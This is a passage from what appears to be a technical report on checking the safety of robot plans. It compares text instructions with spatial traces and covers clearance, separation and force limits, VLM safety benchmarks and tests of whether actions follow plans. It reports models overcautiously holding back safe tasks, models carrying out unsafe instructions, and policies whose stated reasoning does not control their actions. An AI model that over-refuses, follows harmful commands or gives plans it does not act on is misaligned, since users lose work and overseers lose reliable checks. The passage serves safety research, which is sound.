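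A 30 cm gap is half the length of the whole carry. A checker who required it could still approve a trace that kept to the far side of a large table, but would reject many safe routes past the laptop. Better depth cameras would barely reduce the gap, since uncertainty about the laptop's position accounts for only 2.5 cm of it. The gap would shrink much more if the planner also predicted the wrist's rotation and gave more points, because the checker could then use the mug's actual outline and approximate its path more closely.

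## Which safety rules can be checked on a spatial plan and which on text

The 30 cm gap makes sense only if the obstacle is a laptop and the mug has coffee in it, and a trace contains neither fact. If the mug were empty and the obstacle a book, the arm would only have to avoid a collision. The sentence "move the mug to the shelf" names the object and the destination but doesn't specify the route, so it also fits a path over the keyboard.

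The table compares this sentence with three spatial plans for the same movement. The 3D path is a series of gripper positions in room coordinates, without times. The keypoint plan has one point on the mug's handle and one on the shelf. The entries assume that the checker knows where the zone, laptop or person is.

| Rule | Sentence | Flat trace | 3D path | Keypoint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a forbidden zone | No | Can confirm that the gripper stays out, but not that it enters | Yes | Endpoints only |
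| Keep 10 cm from the laptop | No | Only by testing every possible depth | Yes, with the mug's size added | Endpoints only |
| Carry nothing over a person | No | Roughly, from an overhead camera | Yes, if the checker knows when the gripper holds something | Endpoints only |
| Limit speed near people | No | No | Only with times added | No |
| Limit the force of contact | No | No | No | No |
| Keep liquids away from electronics | Partly: it names the mug but not its contents | No | No | Only if the points have labels |

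Systems such as ReKep also calculate a route from the keypoints. A checker who has that route can test it like any other 3D path.

### Zones, clearance and loads over people

A forbidden zone is a region that the robot must never enter, such as the space above a stove. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) lists such zones among its operating rules for robots, along with limits on weight, temperature and the objects a robot may handle. If the plan is a 3D path, a program can test whether any point on it lies inside the zone.

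A flat trace allows a weaker test. Every point in the zone appears inside the zone's outline in the picture, so if the line stays outside the outline, the gripper stays out of the zone at any depth. If the line crosses the outline, the checker can't determine whether the gripper enters the zone, because the trace has no depth. To allow for the mug, the checker should enlarge the zone by the mug's size before drawing the outline. A clearance rule works the same way if the checker also enlarges the laptop by 10 cm in every direction.

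To enforce a rule against carrying things over people, the checker needs data on where the person is, which way is down, and whether the gripper is holding something. HAMSTER's paths mark where the gripper closes and opens, but MolmoAct's traces don't. The checker also needs the gripper's speed, because a dropped mug keeps moving forward as it falls. A mug takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. If it was moving at 20 cm a second when dropped, it travels another 9 cm forward in that time. At 1 m a second, it would travel 45 cm and could land on someone the arm hadn't reached yet.

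### Speed near people

ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, describes four ways for people and industrial robots to share a workspace. In one of them, speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to slow down or stop before a person gets too close. According to the guide *Cobot Safety*, all four are now part of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). ISO (2016) restricts the earlier specification to industrial robots but notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere, so it is sensible to use them to judge a robot that carries mugs around an office.

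The robot must keep a protective separation distance, which is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any moving part that could hurt them. This includes the elbow, which a trace leaves out. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, discuss the calculation in detail. With constant speeds until the robot brakes, it comes to

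S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_h + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the robot's reaction time, and T_s is its stopping time. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C allows for a hand that reaches into the monitored area before the sensors detect it, and Z_h and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

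Assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, 10 cm each for C and Z_h, and 1 cm for Z_r. An arm moving at 0.2 m/s might stop in 0.3 s and cover 3 cm while braking. In metres,

S = 0.64 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.90

An arm moving at 1 m/s might need 0.5 s and 25 cm to stop, which gives

S = 0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 1.52

A person 1.2 m from a robot arm's path can be far enough away if the arm moves slowly but too close if it moves fast, and the trace could be identical in both cases. Neither MolmoAct's traces nor RT-Trajectory's sketches include a speed in metres per second, but a program can calculate one from Xie and colleagues' waypoints because they include the number of control steps.

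A checker also doesn't need times if the controller enforces a top speed. With a limit of 1 m/s, the checker would require a distance of 1.52 m everywhere, even if the arm moved at only 0.2 m/s.

None of these plans includes the person's future movements. In a three-second carry, someone walking towards the arm could cover 4.8 m, so a single check before the start would guarantee the 0.90 m distance only if nobody was within 5.7 m of the path. In an ordinary office, the robot has to keep measuring the distance as it moves.

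*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google model that directs other robot policies, halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' response to people entering the work area is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

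### Limits on force

Positions alone don't determine how hard the arm will press on something. Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* reports that the specification includes data for setting force limits that spare people pain or discomfort. If the mug hits someone's hand and the hand is free to move away, a simple estimate of the peak force is

F = v √(m k)

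where v is the speed of impact, m is the effective mass of the arm and hand together, and k is the stiffness of the hand. With assumed values of 0.5 kg and 75,000 newtons per metre, an impact at 0.2 m/s produces about 39 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 kg. At 1 m/s, the force is five times as great.

A plan that includes timing would help a checker estimate the force of such an impact, but not the force on a hand trapped between the mug and the shelf. The force on a trapped hand depends on how hard the motors push, so the robot needs force sensors or motor limits to control it.

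### The case for measuring distances

One argument for spatial plans is that a distance test produces a number and gives the same answer for the same inputs. The checker can also add the test's error, in centimetres, to the safety margin, which it can't do with a VLM's verdict that a path "looks safe".

Some evidence suggests that geometry predicts collisions well. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied simulated robots that follow directions in everyday language through buildings. Depth measurements and recent movements predicted imminent collisions better than signals from the policies did. The robots also touched obstacles in 38.5 to 56.8 per cent of the runs counted as successful, so checking task success is a poor substitute for checking the distance to obstacles.

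Even exact geometry misses many hazards. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a collision check that replayed each action chunk in a simulator with the objects' true shapes. It flagged any motion in which part of the robot went more than 2 mm into something it wasn't meant to grasp. The check detected 54 of 100 hazards and wrongly flagged 7 of 200 safe motions.

Most of what the check missed didn't involve the robot hitting anything. In another 400 trials, a similar check reduced the number with unwanted contacts from 52 to 11, but the number in which an object fell or lost its support only from 56 to 49, since an arm can avoid unwanted contact and still drop what it is holding. A check on a trace would probably do worse, because Shan and colleagues' program had the full commands for the arms and perfect information about the scene.

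### The case for words and labels

Two identical movements can differ in safety. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of tasks with matching layouts and motions but different risks. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a cooktop. No distance test can distinguish the two, because the risk depends on what the surface is.

Chen and colleagues trained several VLAs only on the safe version of each task. Early in training, π0 completed neither version of a pouring task. By the end, it had learned to pour without learning where pouring was dangerous. It completed the safe version in 24 per cent of runs and the unsafe version, in which the liquid would go over electronics, in 18 per cent.

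Words can also express a bad intention, such as an instruction to ruin a colleague's laptop, and describe hazards that remain after the robot has finished. *SafeStage* (2026) uses the term "unsafe success" for a task that a robot completes in a dangerous way, and points out that many hazards come from physical relations between objects rather than from collisions. A mug left half over the edge of the shelf would be an example, though a distance test could catch this one if someone had written a rule about shelf edges.

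A text check usually needs more than the instruction. "Move the mug to the shelf" leaves out the coffee and the laptop, so a person or a VLM has to look at the scene and label both.

### Combining the two checks

Suppose a checker assesses 60 routes whose lines pass 1 cm, 2 cm and so on up to 60 cm from an obstacle. The mug sticks out 10 cm from the gripping point towards the obstacle, so the line must be at least 20 cm away to leave 10 cm of clearance. Each route comes in four versions, with a full or empty mug and either a laptop or a book.

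Only the full mug beside the laptop needs the 10 cm clearance. In the other three versions, the mug only has to avoid touching the obstacle, so the line must be more than 10 cm from it. Of the 240 cases, 191 are safe and 49 are unsafe. The unsafe cases include 19 with the full mug and the laptop and 10 in each of the other versions.

Without labels, a checker has to treat every mug as full and every obstacle as a laptop. If it requires a 30 cm gap in every case, it rejects all 49 unsafe cases but also 67 safe ones, or 35 per cent. With correct labels, it can require 30 cm for the full mug beside the laptop and 20 cm otherwise. It still rejects all the unsafe cases, but the false alarms drop to 37, or 19 per cent. The allowance for position error, about 8 cm, causes 29 of these, and uncertainty about the mug's angle causes the other 8.

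A checker that has labels but no distances can't tell the 60 routes apart. If it rejects every route for the full mug beside the laptop and approves all the others, it blocks 41 safe cases and allows 30 collisions.

These counts assume that the routes are evenly spread and every measured position is correct. A planner that usually keeps well away from obstacles would cause fewer false alarms. With the more pessimistic 37.5 cm gap, even a checker with perfect labels would reject 69 safe cases. Wrong labels are more dangerous. If a VLM mistook the full mug for an empty one, the checker would approve a line that appeared to be 20 cm from the laptop. With an 8 cm error, the line could be only 12 cm away, leaving 2 cm between the mug and the laptop.

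*Language-Conditioned Path Planning* (2023) describes an early system that combines words with geometry. A network takes a picture, a set of joint positions and a sentence naming the objects the robot may touch, and predicts whether the arm would make unwanted contact in that pose. A path planner uses these predictions to choose a route.

### How well models judge instructions and scenes

Semantic safety concerns hazards that depend on what objects are and what people intend. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are among its best-known tests. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the original version and reported a top alignment rate of 84.3 per cent, using a set of generated rules.

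ASIMOV-2.0 (Jindal and colleagues) includes 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3 per cent accuracy when choosing the most likely type of injury from four options. They were less accurate when asked whether a proposed action would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the risk, which is the kind of question a plan checker has to answer. The best model was right 74 per cent of the time.

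Models did worse still when they had to apply a written rule to positions in a picture. Jindal and colleagues gave them a rule, such as a 20 kg lifting limit, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Between 38.6 and 75 per cent of answers included a forbidden object, depending on the model. These models are now more than a year old, and the weakness seems fairly easy to reduce. After further training on 200 examples, a Gemini Robotics model broke the rules less often than any of the others.

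Newer models still make many mistakes, mostly by being too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from November, pairs pictures with instructions and has models decide whether the robot should proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with constraints. A complete answer must also identify the risk and give a workable next step. For the full mug, the right answer would be to proceed with constraints, such as a route that avoids the laptop.

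Claude Opus 5.5 gave complete answers in 56.1 per cent of these tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 55.8 per cent. When a task needed a safeguard, Claude just told the robot to proceed in only 4.6 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 6.5 per cent. But Claude also held the robot back in 49.2 per cent of the safe tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in 41.7 per cent. The best general-purpose models chose the right type of response in 72.6 per cent of tasks. On a smaller sample, the majority vote of three experts matched the reference in 94.0 per cent, so people still seem considerably better at this.

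A model may judge instructions too strictly as a checker and still carry out dangerous ones when it controls the robot. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on four unsafe instructions. Four of the six usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped object, but no model refused any of the other three tasks more than 5 per cent of the time. The comparison with Cui and colleagues is loose because the tasks differ, but these results are a reason to ask for a separate safety judgment instead of relying on the model controlling the robot to refuse.

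Plans that language models write also need checking. According to *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), 99.5 per cent of GPT-5's plans were feasible but only 81.0 per cent were safe. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 93.0 and 44.8 per cent.

Explicit rules can reduce both kinds of error, at least on small tests. RuleGraph, the method in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), let through no unsafe tasks on a benchmark of 70 instructions when it used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Three other methods let through between 2.9 and 10 per cent. RuleGraph also completed all of a further 40 safe instructions. With so few cases, however, the true rate of false refusals could be as high as about 7 per cent.

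### How well models judge drawn paths

Shan and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models on the same 300 motions as their collision check. Each model received camera pictures, the robot's state and the commanded motion as a list of numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest balanced accuracy, at 73.0 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe motions approved, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

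The three best models then received more information in steps. Pictures of the predicted outcome raised their scores by 2.5 to 3 percentage points, and drawing the gripper's path on the camera image added another 1.5 to 2.5. A description of the task, the exact safety rules and a few examples added 2 to 3 more. GPT-6 Astra had the highest final score, at 81.0 per cent. The drawn path therefore helped about as much as the written information and examples, but the order of the steps may have affected the gains.

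In one set of questions, a robot always made the same knife cut, and only the position of a person's hand on the board changed. Eight of the ten models detected every dangerous cut, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86 per cent of the safe ones. They treated the knife as dangerous wherever the hand was. The models also had trouble with small gaps, and seven of them detected none of the seven cases in which a mug struck the post of a rack. Even with all the extra information, the three best models took a median of 21 to 48 seconds per answer, far longer than the three-second carry.

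Part of the difficulty may be combining many small judgments. In *EgoPathBench*, Zhao, Chen and Yang (2026) asked models to plan a route by choosing numbered points on a picture of a room. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid route 41.7 per cent of the time when the robot's size didn't matter, and 10.0 per cent of the time for a robot 60 cm wide. It was much better at judging single points, with a balanced accuracy of 75.1 per cent for the wide robot. Someone using a VLM to check a path might therefore get better results by asking about each part separately.

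*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested models and one human expert on recognising collisions in short simulated clips or predicting them up to about a second ahead. The models' best score was 56 per cent and the expert's was 74 per cent, on a measure that averages performance over safe motion, collisions with people and collisions with objects.

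False alarms were common when a robot and a person came close without touching. GPT-5.5 predicted a collision in 77.3 per cent of these near misses when it received pictures from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, and in 34.0 per cent when it received a top-down map of their movements instead. The human expert, who had views from four cameras, raised a false alarm in 22.2 per cent. The map helped with predictions but made the models worse at recognising a collision already happening. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) likewise found that the model that best classified the current situation didn't always give the earliest warning.

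### An experiment to compare text with traces

No published study appears to compare text checks and trace checks on the same hazards. Shan and colleagues come closest, but all their models already had the commanded motion as numbers, and the drawn path was added to the predicted pictures. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests physical and semantic safety separately, but it uses VLAs for the first and other models for the second.

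Researchers could make the comparison by combining two existing sets of cases. Chen and colleagues' pairs have the same motion but different objects, while 101 of Shan and colleagues' pairs differ only in the motion. Each checker would receive a case in one of three forms: the instruction with a list of the objects, the trace drawn over plain grey shapes, or the trace with the instruction and labels. A program that measures distances would also check the same traces.

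The instruction and list can't distinguish two motions in the same scene, and a trace over grey shapes can't distinguish a tray from a cooktop, so each should do no better than guessing on one of the two sets. The experiment would show how well each works on the other set, how much the combination improves on both, and how many safe plans each rejects. It should also include cases like the mug and the laptop, where the hazard depends on both the object and the distance. With 200 cases for each form, a rise from 70 to 80 per cent correct would be unlikely to be chance. The experiment should test people as well as VLMs, because the human scores from Wang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues are for pictures and clips, not drawn traces.

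## Testing whether the actions follow the plan

The arm can carry the mug over the keyboard even when the trace keeps well clear of the laptop and both objects are correctly labelled. A design in which a solver carries out the plan rules out most such failures, but when the plan is a conditioning input, someone has to test whether the arm follows it. Success rates don't show this, because a robot can finish its task by a route that isn't in the plan.

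### Agreement and control

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A policy is behaviourally faithful if its actions agree with its stated plan, which a checker can judge from recordings. It is mechanistically faithful if it uses the plan to produce its actions. A checker has to test this by changing the plan and seeing whether the actions change to match.

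Their example is a driving model whose written plan is to keep to its lane. If an experimenter overwrites this with "turn right", a mechanistically faithful model must output a path that turns right, even if the camera image suggests going straight on. For a plan with a single step, the condition is

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

Here o is the camera image, a is the action, and do(z = z′) means that the experimenter replaces the model's plan z with another plan z′. The image is absent from the right-hand side, so a plan used as a conditioning input usually fails this strict standard. A checker can still measure how much the action changes when the plan changes.

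Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always passes a perfect test of agreement. An unfaithful policy can pass too, because it can compute its path straight from the image and write a matching explanation alongside.

A trace can also match the arm's motion without controlling it. If nearly every demonstrator took the mug round the front of the laptop, the trace and the motion could match a thousand times for that reason alone. If someone then put a vase in front of the laptop, the model could draw its trace round the back while the arm still went round the front.

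Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, measured a similar effect with instructions. Four policies succeeded in at least 98 per cent of trials on a set of simulated tasks. When the instruction was changed to name a different object within reach and the scene was kept the same, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent.

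In the same study, simple classifiers could identify the requested object from the networks' internal features, even though that information didn't control the arm. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced success to between 49 and 87 per cent, depending on the policy, so the instruction affected the robot's performance without determining which object it went for. A trace could likewise be present in a controller's features, and even affect its success, without determining the route.

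Better actions don't imply a more faithful plan. Foutter and colleagues compared NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, on 200 scenes. The later version often predicted a better path even when its written reasoning was unchanged or worse.

They also edited pictures of the road, for example by removing a fallen tree, to see whether the model would still change lanes. They call this a direct test of faithfulness, but a new picture can change the reasoning and the path separately, so the picture has to stay the same to isolate the effect of the plan.

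### Changing only the plan

A checker can run most of such a test on recorded data, without moving the robot:

1. Record at least 50 moments from ordinary runs, with the camera images, instruction, robot state and plan for each.
2. Generate the actions twice from the same plan and the same random noise. If the results differ, something else is varying, and the checker has to find it first.
3. Generate the actions again with new noise. The difference is the noise baseline, which is how much the actions vary anyway.
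4. Return to the original noise, change only the plan, and measure how far the actions move and in which direction.
5. Restore the plan and swap in a camera image from another scene. The actions should change here too, since a controller that doesn't respond to the camera can't correct its mistakes.
6. Run whole tasks on the robot with original and changed plans, using an empty mug and a cardboard laptop, and compare both the routes and the success rates.

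In the last step, the checker has to change the plan every time the robot replans. Otherwise, the next plan undoes the change.

The checker can erase a plan by replacing every target with the robot's current position, which makes it a plan to stay still. It can also shift some of the plan's points by a known distance, or swap in a valid plan for another route or object. Shifts and swaps are more informative because a robot that follows the changed plan should make a particular new motion.

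The effect of erasing a plan is harder to interpret. *EWAM* (2026) describes a robot model that predicts future video frames and uses them to choose its actions. Blocking the middle ten layers of the trained model from the video features cut success to 0.25 per cent. In a related experiment without pretraining, models that never had this access in those layers still reached 78 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the full design. The trained model may have failed largely because it had never worked without that input, so its failure doesn't show that the arm carries out the motion in the predicted video.

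Inserting a plan can also disturb the actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) took the text a robot policy had just written and fed it back unchanged. One value in the next action changed by 0.024, while the largest movement in that action was 0.092. Their software had added a second pair of markers around the text, which may explain the difference. A checker should run this control before attributing any change to the plan's content.

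Some models pass only unreadable features to the action expert, so there is no plan to edit. For these models, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a version of the swap test in which experimenters copy internal features from one run into another and check whether the arm reaches for the location expected from the copied features.

### A 10 cm shift and a 1 cm response

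Suppose a trace takes the mug past the laptop with a gap of 6 cm, and the arm's actual path has the same gap. The plan and the motion agree, but both break the 10 cm rule. The checker moves the middle points of the trace 10 cm further from the laptop, which is about 22 steps on MolmoAct's grid at a distance of one metre, and leaves the start and end where they were.

The new trace has a gap of 16 cm and passes. With the same image, instruction and noise, however, the arm's path moves by only 1 cm, so the real gap is 7 cm. The response ratio is

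G = shift of the motion / shift of the plan = 1 cm / 10 cm = 0.1

where the checker measures the motion's shift in the direction in which the plan moved. A ratio of 1 means that the arm follows the change fully, and 0 means that the change has no effect.

A checker needs the noise baseline to know whether the plan has any effect, and the response ratio to know whether the effect is large enough. If new noise typically moves the path by 0.5 cm, the 1 cm response is twice the baseline, so the trace clearly has an effect, though one far too small to protect the laptop. If new noise typically moves the path by 2 cm, the same response is only half the baseline and could be due to noise alone.

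The checker can also use the ratio to set an allowance in centimetres. If a plan departs by D from the route the arm would have taken anyway, the arm misses the plan by about (1 − G) × D. For a 10 cm detour, the miss is 1 cm when G is 0.9 and 9 cm when G is 0.1. The earlier total of 37.5 cm is for an arm that follows the trace exactly, so this miss must be added to it. The arm's response may not be proportional to the detour, so the checker should test detours as large as the ones the robot will need.

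An average ratio can hide dangerous exceptions, so the lowest values matter most. Even if the arm follows all 60 shifted traces, the true failure rate could be nearly 5 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 tests without a failure.

The checker should also shift some traces towards the laptop. A controller that does not follow these traces may be avoiding the laptop, which lowers its ratio but makes the robot safer.

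### Waypoints with almost no effect

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct published test of a spatial plan. They compared their system with five other designs that pass a plan to an executor, including HAMSTER, 3D HAMSTER, GAE and NoTVLA. The reported evaluations of those five designs include sorting failures by cause and retraining with different guidance, but none changes the plan while keeping the other inputs fixed.

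The planner writes up to seven waypoints, and an action expert with 300 million parameters turns each one into a short motion. In the original version, the expert receives the waypoint as a few extra tokens, alongside features from the images and the instruction. The waypoint's endpoint is a target gripper pose in simulation and a set of joint angles on the real robot.

Xie and colleagues define two measures. The first, sensitivity, compares the effect of changing the endpoint with the effect of new random noise:

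S = median ‖a(q + δ, ε) − a(q, ε)‖ / median ‖a(q, ε′) − a(q, ε)‖

Here a(q, ε) is the actions that the expert generates from endpoint q and noise ε, δ is the change to the endpoint, and ε′ is a new sample of noise. The double bars denote the root-mean-square size of the difference, and the medians are over 64 recorded motion segments.

Utility is the loss of task success when the endpoints are erased:

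U = success with the original plan − success with erased endpoints

They erased an endpoint by setting it to the robot's position at the start of the segment, and left the gripper command and the duration unchanged.

In the original version, the expert used the plan's timing a little but hardly used its endpoint. Erasing the endpoint changed the actions by 0.6 per cent of the noise baseline, which is the change caused by new noise alone. Success on the long LIBERO tasks was 91.0 per cent with or without the endpoints. The expert did respond to its other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed the actions by 281 per cent of the baseline, swapping the instruction by 158 per cent, and adding four steps to the waypoint's duration by 19 per cent.

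A clearance check on those waypoints would have been worthless, and nothing in the success rate would have warned the checker.

### A shortcut and a partial fix

To strengthen the waypoint's connection to the expert, Xie and colleagues fed the displacement from the robot's current position to the endpoint into every layer. Sensitivity rose to 348 per cent, but success fell to 15 per cent, and every failed run timed out.

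They attribute this to a shortcut in training. In the demonstrations, the displacement to the next waypoint is roughly the sum of the actions that lead there, so a network that receives the displacement can mostly predict the actions from it. If the gripper has to move 20 cm in ten steps, the network can output ten steps of 2 cm and get a low training error without using the image. But if the planner puts a waypoint 2 cm to one side of a mug's handle, the controller closes the gripper there and misses the handle.

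Xie and colleagues kept the connection to every layer and constrained it in three ways. The expert turns noise into actions over several steps, and a gate now admits the displacement only in the early ones, which set the rough direction. With t falling from 1 for pure noise to 0 for finished actions, the gate's value is

g(t) = (t − 0.2) / 0.3, limited to between 0 and 1

so the connection is fully open until t reaches 0.5 and closed from 0.2 onwards. They also added random errors to the endpoints during training while leaving the correct actions unchanged, so that the network couldn't simply divide up the displacement. In 15 per cent of cases, they hid the endpoint altogether. They made the same changes to the extra tokens, because the network could otherwise have read the exact endpoint there.

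| Connection | Sensitivity to the endpoint | Response to the camera | Success | Cost of erasing the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens only | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0.0 points |
| Every layer, unconstrained | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Every layer, constrained | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The camera column gives each version's response to a new image, relative to the response of the version in the first row. The unconstrained version used an older planner than the other two, but that planner can't explain the failures, because it succeeded in 92.2 per cent of runs with the ordinary connection.

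The table shows why no single measure is enough. The version with the highest sensitivity hardly works, and a checker who looked only at success might accept the version that doesn't use its endpoints. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend reading sensitivity together with utility, success and the response to the camera.

The constrained version is clearly better, but its waypoints still have limited control over the arm. With every endpoint erased, it succeeded in 88.8 per cent of runs, so the robot usually finished the task even though its spatial plan was to stay still. Erasing the endpoint changed the actions less than half as much as new noise did, and about a sixth as much as a new camera image did, though the camera comparison is rough because a new image is a drastic change.

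The training errors also limit how closely the controller can follow a waypoint. Their standard deviation was 0.7 times the usual spread of displacements in the demonstrations. If that spread were 10 cm, the controller would have trained on endpoints that were typically about 7 cm off. This helps it cope with a poor planner, but an error of 7 cm would use up most of the mug's margin.

The results also leave out much of what a checker of traces needs. Xie and colleagues tested gripper poses, which give the controller more information than a trace on an image. They report the effect of erasing endpoints but not of shifting them, so the response ratio is unknown. They trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. They report sensitivity and utility only in simulation. On the real robot, the constrained version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and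 the two versions without the new connection in 48 and 46, differences too small to show which version is better.

### Half a second per plan

Xie and colleagues also made the planner faster. The original planner wrote its waypoints one token at a time, which took up to 57 passes through the language model in simulation and 120 on the two-armed robot. The new planner produces a whole waypoint in each pass and needs at most 8 passes. On the real robot, the time per plan fell from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds, and the time per full request, which includes the action expert, fell from 1,266 to 293 milliseconds. The arms moved for 66 per cent of the running time, up from 29 per cent.

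The robot requests a new plan after carrying out the motion for the first waypoint, which takes about half a second. At 20 cm a second, the arm covers 10 cm on each plan, so a 60 cm carry would take about six plans. The later waypoints in a plan are forecasts that the robot usually replaces before it reaches them. A person can't review plans at this rate. A program that reviewed each plan in 100 milliseconds would lengthen each cycle by about an eighth, which seems acceptable.

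### Tests on written reasoning

Researchers seem to have run more of these tests on written plans than on spatial ones, and the results are mixed even for a single policy. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a manipulation policy that writes a short description of the scene and the next step before each chunk of ten actions.

Yin and colleagues tested the policy on LIBERO with its own text, with the text blanked out and with random text. Average success was 96.8 per cent with its own text, 96.5 per cent with blanks and 85.1 per cent with random text. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, random text reduced success from 96.8 to 60.2 per cent. They suggest that the policy uses the text when it is coherent and otherwise relies on learned responses to the image. Blanking out a plan can therefore make it look irrelevant even when a misleading plan would reduce success.

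They also argue that reinforcement learning makes the text matter. When they restricted the robot's joints in the simulator, success fell by 32.0 points before this training and by 24.4 points after it. But blanking the text under those conditions lowered success by 4.3 points before the training and 3.8 after it, so the masking test provides no evidence that the text had become more important. In a separate comparison, a version trained without text reached 93.8 per cent on ordinary LIBERO, compared with 97.0 per cent for the full version. This shows that the text is useful, but not that the actions follow it.

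In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is correctable if someone can detect and fix its mistakes as the model writes, and actionable if those fixes change the robot's behaviour in the intended direction. They trained a monitor that estimates whether a partly written explanation will be correct and, if not, steers the model towards better wording.

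A newer version of Alpamayo had both properties. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's text referred to the green light for traffic going straight on. When the researchers substituted text about the arrow, the predicted path had the car slowing towards a stop. Across the test set, the monitor raised the share of correct explanations from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. In 300 difficult simulated drives, it reduced the collision rate from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. Over all 888 drives, the fall was much smaller, from 16.2 to 15.3 per cent, and could be due to chance.

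The corrections made DeepThinkVLA's reasoning more accurate but did not improve its task success. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, and the share of correct choices of action from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent. Task success went from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent over 1,509 simulated runs, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures.

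Karnik and colleagues also compared the intentions stated in the policy's text with the movement of its fingers. When the original text included an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved that way in 9.0 per cent of cases, the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and less than 2 mm in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may not be failures to follow the text, since the text can mention grasping a mug while the arm is still approaching it. Timing is a less plausible explanation for the movements in the opposite direction.

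They then replaced the text in 100 runs. Success was 86 per cent with the original text, 89 with correct text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with none. Reversing the stated action, so that "grasp" became "release", also gave 91 per cent. Gripper commands changed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks, but gibberish changed them about as often as meaningful edits did. The text therefore affected the actions, but the actions did not follow its meaning. A test that measured only how much the actions changed would have missed this.

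### When the image leaves the goal open

Trinh and colleagues found that text controlled the same policy more strongly, because they chose tasks whose goal can't be determined from the image. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a single scene, and only the words specify what to do. The researchers replaced object names in the instruction, in the policy's written reasoning or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

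| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, inserting the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved. This is good evidence that the actions depend on the information about objects in the text. The text controls the actions only partly, though, since success stayed 38.0 points below the normal rate. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points.

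They also watched five runs of the stove task in which only the reasoning was wrong. In three runs the text named an object that wasn't in the scene, and the robot still turned on the stove. In the other two the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot acted on that instead. Five runs can only suggest a pattern, but this one is worrying because the more plausible mistakes were the ones that misled the robot.

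In an earlier set of tests, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three groups of tasks. The average drop across all four groups was about 8 points. With 100 runs, Karnik and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than about 10 points, so the two studies may not conflict.

DeepThinkVLA seems to respond less to spatial words than to object names. Karnik and colleagues report that an earlier version of Trinh and colleagues' work found the policy sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms. In the current version, swapping object names is the most damaging of six kinds of edit. When Karnik and colleagues reversed the spatial statements in their own test, the success rate was 88 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the original text. If DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would pass to the left of the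 laptop, a checker would therefore have little reason to rely on that statement. A trace might be more reliable because it gives positions directly, but this would need to be tested on a trace.

### The missing test on MolmoAct

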